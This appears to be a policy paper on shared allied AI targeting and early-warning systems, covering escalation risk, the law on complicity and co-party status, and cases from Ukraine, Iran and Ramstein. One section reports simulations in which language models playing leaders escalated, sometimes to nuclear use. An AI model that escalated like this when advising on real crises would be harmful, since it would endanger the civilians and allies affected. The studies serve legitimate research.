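Suppose a commander must decide whether to fire on a warning. For an unmanned drone over his own country, firing by mistake might do 1 unit of harm and not firing on a correct warning might do 20, so he should fire if the warning has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. Firing by mistake on vehicles across the border could start a war. If that would do 1,000 units of harm and not firing on a correct warning would do 100, he should be at least 91 per cent sure before he fires. But if allies would bear 70 per cent of the harm from a mistaken war and he counts only his own country's share, he will count 300 units instead of 1,000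 and fire at 75 per cent.

The numbers are made up, but they suggest why allies might safely delegate decisions to shoot down drones in advance while leaving governments to decide on strikes on foreign soil. The RSIS commentary proposes a similar distinction for AI warnings. It recommends asking whether a response is visible or reversible, and whether it creates commitments or closes off other options. Moving troops into shelters would do well on most of these tests, while firing on the trucks would fail all of them.

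### Language models as leaders

Because researchers cannot stage a real crisis, some have used language models to play national leaders. An early and influential 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulations of eight invented countries over 14 days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises the study as finding that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. These models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly for the experiments that followed it.

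Settings and instructions can change a model's tendency to escalate. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Leaving the temperature at 1 but adding fewer than 50 words telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57 per cent. The simulated countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, and the researchers did not measure whether restraint had any disadvantages for them.

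In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to intervene in five types of conflict on a scale from 0 to 100. Its average rating was highest when a partner asked for help against an invasion, at 43 compared with 35 overall. This may not show a readiness to fight for allies, because it was also the only scenario in which the model would be repelling another state's invasion. The question was also badly worded for this scenario, since it asked whether to invade "Country B", which was the partner. Average scores for other models ranged from 2 to 39, so the results depended heavily on the choice of model.

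In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

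Payne also built accidents into the games. The program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended. Two of the three times a player reached all-out nuclear war happened this way. These accidents resemble the error route, in which the adversary sees an attack but does not know that a wrong label caused it.

A larger study found much more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models a list of options in 76 crisis scenarios, with different countries and wordings. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though the rate of nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 per cent. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Two allies that each asked such a model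 the same question once might therefore get different advice.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, which is half the rate Payne observed. The rest probably reflects the design of the games, in which models had to win or lose against an opponent that was also escalating.

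None of these simulations let allies talk to each other. Payne's games had two leaders, and allies mattered only as an audience for the leaders' credibility. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that consulting an alliance was not among the options. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, Canada, Russia and NATO in a dispute over Greenland. All eight models became more escalatory when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. But a single player represented NATO, so the simulation could not show its members failing to reach consensus. Simulations like these can show how a model's advice changes with a deadline or a few words in the prompt, which is useful to know before an officer relies on that advice, but they cannot show how a prime minister would weigh an ally's objection.

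In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame with fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from twelve NATO countries, with ChatGPT playing Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the scenario, in which a Russian drilling platform escorted by warships anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each turn the allies had 30 minutes to agree on a response. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, but any country could still act alone.

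When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia, played by an AI, blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The allies then split over whether to keep up the pressure or show restraint. Some participants felt rushed by how quickly the AI replied. The AI never threatened to use nuclear weapons, and specialists on Russia found it calmer and more logical than the real government. Its instructions penalised escalation, which may explain much of this restraint.

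Wolfe designed the exercise to test the AI as an opponent, not to test NATO's decision-making, and does not report how often the allies ran out of time. The game also let a majority decide, which made agreement easier than it is in the real Council. One exchange does illustrate how another participant can catch an error in half an hour. The AI had justified a Russian exclusion zone by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones.

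## When does sharing data make a state a participant in its ally's war?

If the border state fires before its allies have consulted, the host state's government will want to know whether it broke international law by helping with the strike, and whether it has become a party to the armed conflict, meaning one of the states legally at war. It will also want to know whether the adversary will attack it regardless of the legal answers.

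Whether a state is a party to a war, whether it has broken the law, and whether the adversary will attack it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A state that sells bombs to an ally, knowing that the ally will drop them on civilians, may break the law without becoming a party. A state that helps fight off an invasion is a party but may have done nothing unlawful. An adversary may also attack a state that is not a party and has broken no law, as Iran attacked Oman.

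### Responsibility for an ally's wrongful act

The main rule on helping another state to break international law is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. In 2007 the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law, which binds states generally, even though the articles are not a treaty. A state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful, and if the act would also have been wrongful if the aiding state had committed it. According to the commission's commentary in the United Nations edition of the articles, the aid must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential. The aiding state is responsible only for its own contribution.

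Shared data can easily contribute enough to count as assistance. Lawyers disagree more about the helper's state of mind, because the article mentions only knowledge, while the commentary also requires that the helper meant to facilitate the wrongful act. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021) describes two camps. Those who require intent fear that a looser rule would discourage useful cooperation, for example against terrorism. Those who think knowledge is enough reply that a government could otherwise arm a state it knew would commit war crimes and escape responsibility because the crimes were not its purpose.

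Milanovic would accept either intent to help the wrongful act or awareness that it will follow. He would also accept wilful blindness, when officials deliberately avoid learning what they would otherwise have known. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) sets a lower standard and would count a state that "should have known". Most governments have not said which standard they accept.

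In the invented case, the host state is probably not responsible under most of these standards. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse the border state's attack. If it would, the host state did not assist a wrongful act. Otherwise, the host state did not know what made the attack wrongful, because it believed the trucks were rocket launchers. Only the "should have known" standard could make it responsible, and only if its analysts should have caught the mistake.

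The escalation route is riskier for the host state. If its officials know that the vehicles are bridging trucks and that the border state intends to destroy them without a lawful reason, sending fresh coordinates would probably meet even Milanovic's standard.

### When a helper becomes a party

No treaty defines when help makes a state a party to a conflict. *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, derives two tests from existing law and state practice. The help must be directly connected to hostilities, meaning acts intended to harm the enemy, and the helper must cooperate or coordinate with another party on those acts. The helper must also know how its partner is using the help. It need not want to be a party, and an enemy's accusation does not make it one.

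By these tests, a state can routinely pass on intelligence under a standing agreement without becoming a party to the conflict. Passing on intelligence about a specific target may make it a party, because locating and verifying a target are steps in the targeting cycle.

Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, takes a similar approach in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022). He asks whether the state sharing information meant to contribute to a specific operation, how much the information helped, how integral it was, and how soon the ally used it. Another leading lawyer, Sir Christopher Greenwood, wrote in 2008 that intelligence support does not make a state a party to the conflict. Schmitt acknowledges that states have not agreed on a test.

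The table applies the approaches of Wentker and colleagues and of Schmitt to the five levels of sharing. In Greenwood's view, sharing intelligence at any level would not make a state a participant in the conflict.

| What the state shares | Does it become a party? | What could make it responsible for an unlawful strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Unlikely if routine; possible if its drone follows one target for one attack | Knowing what the ally plans and why it is unlawful |
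| Detections and tracks | No for general warning; probably for an exact position meant for a particular strike | The same, and it is harder to deny for a single target |
| The model | No, if the ally runs it | Knowing that the ally uses it for unlawful strikes |
| Recommendations | Probably, if the sharing state runs the system for a specific operation | Knowing that the recommended target is unlawful |
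| Authority to act | Very probably, once its detection sets off the ally's weapon | What its officials knew when they approved or kept the connection |

Sharing early warning data may also make a state a party to the war. General news that an adversary is massing troops would not. But Schmitt would treat the sender as a party if its information lets an ally quickly avoid a particular strike, and Wentker and colleagues would do so if its intelligence lets the ally disrupt one. If Japanese radar data helped South Korea shoot down a North Korean missile, Japan might become a party even though its actions were entirely defensive and lawful.

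Once a state becomes a party to a war, the laws of war generally allow the enemy to attack its armed forces, and they require the state to protect civilians and prisoners. But party status does not itself entitle the enemy to use force, because the UN Charter separately forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Wentker and colleagues write that there is no right of self-defence "against a lawful act of self-defence".

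That principle could matter to the other allies in the invented case. Suppose the border state's attack was unlawful and the adversary needed to hit the airfield to stop further attacks. The missile strike might then be lawful self-defence, in which case the allies would have no right to respond with force under Article 5. If the adversary fired only to punish, its strike would be unlawful. The allies might have to decide whether the strike was lawful before they knew what the trucks were carrying.

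### What does a state know when a model made the recommendation?

A court would ask what officials knew, because a model cannot know anything in the legal sense. According to Milanovic, the knowledge of an intelligence officer who shares the data can count as the state's knowledge, even if ministers know nothing. He adds that different parts of a government may hold pieces of information that nobody puts together.

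Automatic sharing makes such gaps more likely. Suppose the host state's software identifies the column and sends its position to the border state, and nobody in the host state opens the report. The commander has everything he needs from the host state, but none of its officials knows about the strike. The host state would probably be neither responsible nor a party to the war, even though it helped more than a state whose officer discussed the target by telephone.

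In *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, the closing post of an online discussion of his book, Wentker argues that the existing tests can cover AI. Under the first test, the result depends on who operates the system. If the helper runs it and supplies target data for specific operations, the data count like any other target intelligence. If the ally runs it, the helper has only supplied a tool, like a rifle. On this view, a state that gives its ally a classifier is further from being a party to the war than one that sends the classifier's results, even if the ally fires at the same targets.

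The distinction is harder to apply to MSS NATO, which runs on NATO's own servers and holds data from many members. If a Dutch drone supplies the video, an American model labels it and a Polish officer requests the target, it is unclear which state operated the system. Wentker accepts that the operator can be hard to identify, and suggests that the law may have to give more weight to the decision to deploy an automated system, since officials may know little about the individual decisions that follow.

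Error rates raise a different problem. Suppose tests show that 5 per cent of a model's targets are wrong, and a state sends its ally 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one target is wrong is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

so officials can be 99.4 per cent sure that the list contains a mistake without knowing where it is. Not every mistaken strike is unlawful, since the attacker may have taken all the precautions it could. Even if one is, general knowledge that mistakes happen probably falls short of the knowledge that Article 16 requires. Milanovic argues that human rights law and the laws of war may set a lower standard for serious violations, under which knowingly taking a risk could be enough.

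A state's claim of ignorance becomes less believable as incidents repeat. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* discusses American strikes against suspected drug boats in 2025. It argues that after 20 openly announced strikes, no state sharing the boats' locations could claim not to know how the United States might use them. Similarly, if an investigation showed that the classifier mistakes bridging trucks for launchers, an ally that kept sending out the same labels would have a much weaker excuse if the mistake happened again.

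The receiving state has duties too. Opinio Juris' *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine* (2022) asks how far Ukraine must verify a target when its only information comes from a partner, and whether the partner could be accountable for civilian deaths.

### Target information for Ukraine

The United States and other NATO members have given Ukraine information about Russian targets since the first months of the 2022 invasion. That May, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told Congress that the United States had "opened the pipes". Schmitt cites press reports that the United States gave Ukraine the locations of mobile Russian headquarters, and that Ukraine combined these with intercepted messages to kill Russian generals. Other allies reportedly supplied intelligence in real time.

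Ukraine also asked the United States about a ship in the Black Sea. American officials identified it as the cruiser Moskva and confirmed its position, and Ukraine sank it. The officials said they had not known that Ukraine would attack and had no part in the decision. If their account is true, sharing the position would not make the United States a participant in the war under Schmitt's approach, because he requires an intention to help a particular operation. Their account is hard to believe in full, since a country at war that asks for an enemy warship's position could obviously use it to attack the ship.

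American officials chose their words carefully when describing their help to Ukraine. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said the United States provided "battlefield intelligence" but did not share the locations of senior commanders or take part in Ukraine's targeting decisions. The Washington Post reported that month that American rules also forbade helping Ukraine hit targets inside Russia. In 2025 the New York Times reported that American officers at a base in Wiesbaden, Germany, had regularly given Ukraine the coordinates of Russian forces, calling these "points of interest" instead of targets.

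The legal tests depend on facts, so describing the support differently would not change the result. Schmitt concluded in 2022 that if the reports were accurate, the supporting states had arguably become parties to the conflict. He also considered their help lawful, because Ukraine was defending itself. The states' careful wording may have mattered more politically, because it avoided an open admission that Russia's leaders might have felt obliged to respond to.

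Russian officials described Western help to Ukraine as participation in the war. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said in 2022 that NATO was fighting Russia "through a proxy", and Russia claimed that the United States was coordinating operations and taking a direct part in the hostilities. In September 2024 President Vladimir Putin said that if NATO countries let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, they would be at war with Russia, because the missiles depended on Western satellite data and personnel.

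In November 2024, the United States allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Russia then loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin said Russia had a right to strike military sites in the countries whose weapons Ukraine was using. In the first three years of the war, though, Russia did not openly attack a base in any of those countries.

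Russia did respond in other ways. British courts convicted men of burning down a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine, an attack that prosecutors linked to Russia's Wagner group. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. In September 2022 a Russian fighter had released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft with up to 30 people on board. Russia blamed a malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted this, but the BBC later reported that the pilot had misunderstood an order and believed he had permission to fire. The missile missed. If it had hit, the error might have brought Britain into the war more quickly than any legal finding about the intelligence it shared.

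### British bases in the war with Iran

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Britain refused a US request to use its bases. According to press accounts cited in Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* (2026), the attorney general had advised that agreeing could make Britain complicit in an unlawful attack. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression also includes letting another state use one's territory for such an attack, but that clause does not mention data. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) expresses doubt that permission to use a base, without deeper involvement, would always make a state a participant in the war.

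In 1986, American aircraft flew from Britain to bomb Libya. Libya held Britain partly responsible, and Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. Libya reportedly fired two missiles at an American navigation station on the Italian island of Lampedusa, although Italy had not taken part in the raid. Both missiles fell in the sea.

Britain changed its answer on 1 March, after Iran had struck several Gulf states. In *PM statement on Iran*, Starmer (2026) said the United States could use British bases for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in storage or on their launchers. He insisted that Britain was not joining the strikes. The UK Government's legal summary relied on collective self-defence, under which a state may help another state that has been attacked and asks for help.

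Reuters' *UK approves US use of British bases to strike Iran missile sites* (2026) reported that on 20 March the UK government extended its permission for US use of British bases to include strikes on Iranian missile sites that were attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The bases were Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* (2026).

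#### Could Britain keep defence and offence apart?

The University of Birmingham's *UK Government’s legal position on UK’s involvement in the Iran crisis* found the government's reasoning more careful than the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Most critics accepted the principle but doubted that Britain could apply it. Just Security's article on the British position points out that the same American bases, commanders and intelligence systems supported both the defence of the Gulf and the wider campaign against Iran. Striking a launcher about to fire at Kuwait is defensive, but striking a missile factory could be both defensive and offensive. The justification would also end if Iran stopped attacking the Gulf states.

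Chatham House adds that American pilots might find it hard to accept that they could destroy missiles aimed at Qatar but not those aimed at their own forces. It also argues that Britain was in a sense already a party to the conflict between Iran and the Gulf states, because British jets had been shooting down Iranian missiles and drones. Just Security considers those interceptions lawful, so Britain could have been a party to a defensive conflict while trying to stay out of the offensive one.

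To enforce its limits, Britain needed to know what the Americans were hitting. Al Carns, a defence minister, would not publish a list of strikes or confirm that Britain approved individual targets, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*. Britain may have checked targets in secret. But Chatham House reported that, according to the American commander, AI tools had cut some of his staff's work from hours or days to seconds, and a British lawyer would have struggled to review targets at that speed.

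Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to the attorney general about the separate danger that Britain might become involved in violations of the laws of war. Even a lawful defensive campaign can include an unlawful strike on civilians.

The government explained much less about intelligence. Starmer's statement covered bases, jets and help against drones but did not mention sharing intelligence with the United States. In an answer on 13 April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026), Carns wrote only that the government considers the legality of all operational support to allies. That support presumably includes intelligence, but the answer sets no public limit on sharing it comparable to the one on bases. A shared system could have passed a target's coordinates to American planners even while Britain was refusing the United States the use of its bases.

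#### What Iran attacked

Iran did not accept the British distinction. It said that letting American forces attack from British bases was "participating in aggression", according to *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. Chatham House points out that Iranian commanders could not tell which American strikes were meant to protect the Gulf states.

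On 2 March a drone hit the runway at Akrotiri, a British base in Cyprus, and caused limited damage. Defenders later intercepted two more heading for the base. The attack came a day after Starmer's announcement, but that does not prove the announcement caused it. Iran had already narrowly missed British personnel in Bahrain on 28 February, while Britain was still refusing to help. Akrotiri was not one of the two bases Britain had opened to the American strikes, though it was much closer to Iran than Fairford.

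The Gulf states suffered far more. Iran declared all bases and assets of "hostile forces in the region" legitimate targets. It attacked the American air headquarters in Qatar and the American naval headquarters in Bahrain, but also airports, hotels and ports. The United Arab Emirates alone counted 165 ballistic missiles and 541 drones in the first days. Several Gulf governments had tried to talk the United States out of the war and said they had not let it launch attacks from their territory.

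Just Security argues that Iran could lawfully strike American forces in a host country if those forces were taking part in the attack, but could not lawfully strike hotels, or countries that gave no help. Iran therefore had a legal justification for some of its strikes and carried out others without one.

### The Ramstein judgment

American drone pilots have used a satellite station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, to relay data to and from drones thousands of kilometres away. Two Yemeni men lost two relatives in a 2012 drone strike on the village of Khashamer in Yemen. In a dispute with Germany over the base, they argued that the country had a duty to protect people from such strikes.

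In 2019 a court in Münster partly agreed, ordering the government to make sure that the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in line with international law (German Practice in International Law, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). A higher court reversed that ruling, and on 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the men's complaint. It held that Germany had not broken the law by failing to monitor or prevent the strikes (Jones, *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*, 2025).

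The court did accept that Germany has a general duty to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the laws of war, even for people abroad whom another state endangers. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) notes that the court had never before recognised the possibility of such a duty in a case entirely outside Germany. The duty requires action only if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate international law. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court found no such risk, so it left open whether Ramstein was a sufficient connection.

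*No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), a statement by ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the men, called this a missed chance to send a strong signal. The judgment still leaves room for a future case with better evidence of systematic violations. One mislabelled column would probably not meet that standard, but classifier errors that repeatedly led to missile strikes on civilian buildings might, if the government knew and did nothing.

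The ruling applies German constitutional law. It does not settle what Article 16 requires or whether relaying signals makes Germany a party to a conflict, and it gives an adversary no reason to refrain from attacking Ramstein.

### Whom does the adversary strike?

The fourth link in the chain is the adversary's retaliation against the wider alliance, which legal status predicted poorly in both wars. Russia did not openly attack US bases, even though the United States was arguably a party to the war in Ukraine. Iranian drones hit a port in Oman, which was not a party to the war with Iran.

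Fear of the consequences probably explains much of the difference. Russia risked war with a nuclear-armed alliance if it attacked a NATO base, and it could keep fighting in Ukraine without doing so. The United States was already attacking Iran and, with Israel, had killed its supreme leader, so Iran had much less to lose. American forces in the Gulf were also within Iran's reach. The careful limits on help to Ukraine may also have contributed to Russian restraint, but Ukraine's supporters loosened them over time without provoking an open attack on their bases.

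Neither war offers a clear case of an adversary attacking a country only because it shared data. Iran attacked bases, ports and cities within its reach, and Russia's most dangerous encounters with Western forces involved aircraft it could see. An adversary may not know whose sensor supplied a target, so a state that contributes only data should be safer than one that lends an airfield, unless the adversary learns of its role or assumes that everyone connected to a common system took part.

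The earlier made-up example assumed a 50 per cent chance that the adversary would retaliate against the alliance, which put the risk of entrapment at one in 500 per episode. The risk would fall to one in 2,500 if the adversary behaved more as Russia did and the chance was 10 per cent, and rise to about one in 280 if it behaved more as Iran did and the chance was 90 per cent. The host state's airfield is visible and within range, so the state's safety would depend mostly on whether the adversary still wanted to keep the war small after losing forty trucks and their crews.

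## Can partners use a shared system to restrain each other?

The host state would be safest if the border state never fired on the trucks, and a shared system gives it some ways to prevent that. The host state sees the same column on its own screens, so it can tell the border state that the label looks wrong. It can also stop supplying drone video. But if the host state relies on the system as much as the border state does, it may be reluctant to quarrel with its partners.

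### How sharing could hold an ally back

With a shared picture, the host state's officers could telephone the border state while the column of trucks was still moving. Otherwise, they might hear about it only after the strike. They would probably have more influence if they could point to the folded bridge sections in the video than if they only urged caution.

A state can withhold help without persuading anyone. If the border state has no suitable drones, it may be unable to hit a moving column without the host state's video. Governments can also refuse the use of their territory. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. The paper suggests that the South Korean or German government might object if an ally wanted to use such weapons from its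 soil.

A threat to cut off data should work when the ally expects to lose more than it would gain by acting. Suppose a strike is worth B to the ally, losing the data would cost it W, and it sees a probability q that the supplier will carry out the threat. It holds back if

qW > B

With made-up values of W = 50 and q = 0.4, the expected loss is 20, so the ally gives up a strike worth 10 to it but goes ahead with one worth 30. A government that believes its country's survival is at stake may value the strike so highly that no threat of this kind will stop it.

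### How dependence could pull an ally in

The same calculation applies when the supplier wants the ally to join a war. If the ally again sees a 40 per cent chance of losing the data if it refuses, it will join whenever its losses from joining would be below 20. A supplier with enough leverage to restrain an ally therefore also has enough to pull it into a war, which would be reverse entrapment.

The supplier may not need to make a threat, because officials who depend on its missile warnings might avoid disputes with it as a precaution. This would leave little evidence for historians. Britain is a counterexample, since it relies heavily on American intelligence but refused in February 2026 to let the United States attack Iran from British bases. It agreed to a more limited use of the bases once Iran had attacked the Gulf states.

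### The suspension of March 2025

On 28 February 2025, President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. The United States stopped military aid to Ukraine on 3 March and confirmed two days later that it had also stopped sharing intelligence. Lastovyria (2026), in *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, writes that Trump wanted to force Ukraine to negotiate. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it would accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did, and the United States resumed military aid and intelligence sharing.

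Ukraine's negotiating position changed, but the loss of US intelligence was only one possible reason. Zelensky offered a truce in the air and at sea on 4 March, after US weapons deliveries stopped but before Washington confirmed the intelligence cut. Ukraine also had an interest in showing Trump that Russia was the obstacle to peace.

Ukraine kept attacking Russia. On the night before the talks it launched one of its largest drone attacks of the war, and Russia reported shooting down 337 drones, many of them near Moscow. That same month, Ukrainian troops lost most of the ground they held in Russia's Kursk region. They were already in difficulty, so it is hard to say how much the missing intelligence contributed.

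This is a weak test of whether withholding data can stop an ally from escalating, because the United States was not trying to prevent a particular strike.

### The refinery strikes of October 2026

A dispute in October 2026 was closer to the escalation route, because the United States objected specifically to Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries. It had been helping with those strikes a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Euromaidan Press' *US Intelligence helps Ukraine strike Russian oil refineries*. The Euromaidan Press article put the number of damaged refineries at 16 out of 38. By October 2026, the war with Iran had driven up fuel prices, and Trump had made a deal to import Russian diesel and blamed Ukraine's strikes for the cost of fuel.

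CNN reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had warned both Ukraine and its European allies. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026), the administration threatened to stop sharing intelligence and to suspend European purchases of American weapons for Ukraine unless the strikes on refineries ended. The threat also put pressure on European governments that had not carried out the strikes.

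Trump had announced a truce on energy targets the day before. Ukraine paused its refinery strikes for two days, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries as Zelensky says ‘we’re done’* (2026). The Kremlin said Ukraine had never stopped, and the Associated Press could not verify either account (*Ukraine resumes attacks on Russian oil refineries*, 2026). Lastovyria reports that Ukraine received no early warning of ballistic missiles on 13 and 14 October, and that people in Kyiv woke to explosions before any siren sounded. Ukraine hit a refinery in the Ryazan region on 15 October.

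The American and Ukrainian governments disagree about whether intelligence sharing was suspended. Zelensky said American officers had threatened to block intelligence and that the interruption was deliberate. Rubio replied that "there's been no pause", according to Ammon News' *Rubio denies US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026). American officials blamed weather and technical problems.

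A Ukrainian aviation expert quoted by Lastovyria thought it very unlikely that several highly reliable systems would fail at once. That is true if the failures were independent, but the systems might have shared a fault. There is better evidence about Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use, which also slowed down that week. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the American government controls any limits on the speed of the military version. This makes a deliberate slowdown more plausible but does not establish what happened to the missile warnings. According to Zelensky, the warnings had resumed by 20 October (Murdoch 2026, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*).

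If the United States did cut the warnings, the cut changed Ukraine's behaviour for a few days at most. Ukraine resumed its strikes before Zelensky said the warnings were back. He told the Financial Times that he would consider another pause only in return for more Patriot interceptors. In mid-November the Pentagon's policy chief was still criticising Ukraine's deep strikes, and Germany's defence minister called the criticism stupid, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 192 · Pentagon faults Ukraine’s deep strikes, Berlin objects* (2026). Ukraine was fighting for its survival, and Russian attacks had just left 600,000 people without power, so it had strong reasons to keep striking even without the warnings.

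Withholding early warning is also a poor way to restrain an ally that might escalate. Civilians need warnings to reach shelter, and a government that expects no warning of the next attack has more reason to strike first. A supplier would do better to withhold target coordinates and keep sharing warnings, though this is harder if one system provides both.

### Britain and the boat strikes

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Britain, which has territories there, had for years given it intelligence on such boats so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews. CNN reported on 11 November that Britain had stopped sharing this intelligence more than a month earlier, because British officials considered the strikes unlawful and did not want to be complicit. The British government declined to discuss intelligence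 matters, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false.

If CNN was right, Britain's decision did not restrain the United States. By the end of December, American forces had carried out more than 30 strikes and killed more than 100 people. They had their own aircraft, ships and satellites in the area, so losing the British reports made little difference.

Britain may still have achieved its aim, since a state can stop contributing to an act it thinks unlawful without changing its partner's conduct. The host state in the invented case could protect its legal position in the same way by withdrawing its video. But it would be no safer from missiles if the border state fired anyway and the adversary blamed the airfield. There is no public evidence that the United States punished Britain by withholding intelligence, which counts a little against the dependence argument. But Britain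 never announced its refusal, which made it easy to overlook.

### European dependence on American military AI

European governments would find it much harder to manage without American data than the United States did without British data. They also increasingly disagree with Washington about military AI. A November brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia (ICDS, 2026) traces this divergence.

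NATO members had begun to agree on principles for the responsible use of AI, largely under American leadership, and European governments assumed that the systems they bought from the United States would continue to comply with those principles. Under the second Trump administration, ICDS writes, competition with China led the United States to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. A presidential memorandum calls for the armed forces to adopt the most advanced models faster, and the Pentagon's AI strategy has similar aims. The United States increasingly prioritizes speed and rejects regulatory constraints, while European governments care more about safety, transparency and accountability.

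In a shared targeting system, this could become a dispute over how much testing an update needs. NATO controls the updates to MSS NATO, Colonel Arnel David said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. This gives it some protection, since it can presumably decline an update it distrusts. But it could not easily replace the software if American support ended, and controlling the software does not give NATO the satellites that supply its data.

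ICDS argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, including advanced models that coordinate operations on land, at sea and in the air. That would make it easier for them to refuse an American request, but it would also remove one way for the United States to restrain them. Washington could refuse to support a reckless strike if the border state's targeting depended on an American model, but not if it depended on a European one.

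Software is probably easier to replace than sensors. *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine* (Hoffmann, 2026) concludes that, before the 2030s, Europe cannot replace the American satellites that detect missile launches. Until then, a headquarters running French or German software would still depend on the United States for the first sign of a launch.

#### Would separate systems restore independent checks?

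A European system would provide a useful second opinion only if it made different mistakes, which is unlikely if it relied on American satellites and the same labelled images. A country with its own radars and images might offer a better check even if it ran American software.

Separate systems could also leave allies unable to see what their partners are doing. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* considers "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO and the European Union a greater danger than competition between their approaches. If the host state's system could not exchange data with the border state's, the host state could not dispute a false alarm, although it also could not spread one.

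In *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, Fix and Fiott (2026) compare three models for European defence: a NATO run mainly by Europeans, a defence union within the EU, and a coalition of willing states that would include Ukraine. They regard the coalition as the most flexible but warn that its lack of central planning and decision-making could be damaging in a crisis. The coalition would also tie its members' systems to those of a country that Russia is already attacking or may attack again, which would make the risk of entrapment more immediate.

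Vimont's title, *Separable, not Separate* (2026), suggests a compromise that could also apply to software. Each state would connect its sensors and its own classifier to the common system but could disconnect them and carry on alone. The allies would keep the benefits of pooling, and each would have less to fear from a threat to cut it off. They would have to pay for some equipment twice and practise working without the common system. Kunertova recommends rehearsed secondary systems and more varied sources of early warning for another reason, to help NATO withstand an attack on its networks.

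### Safeguards

Allies can also reduce the risk without leaving the shared system. The table shows which link in the chain each safeguard mainly weakens and how far anyone has put the safeguard into practice.

| Safeguard | Link | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats enforced in software | Action | Planners may not see useful evidence | Available in MSS NATO; no published test |
| National officers who can refuse targets | Action | Slower approval | Used in several wars, with mixed results |
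| Two physically different sensors | Error, acceptance | Delay and missed attacks | Used in missile warning; not a published rule for AI targeting |
| Provenance and confidence labels | Acceptance | May reveal sources | Proposed; NATO already labels data for secrecy |
| Joint testing | Error, acceptance | Slower updates | Joint exercises exist; no published error rates |
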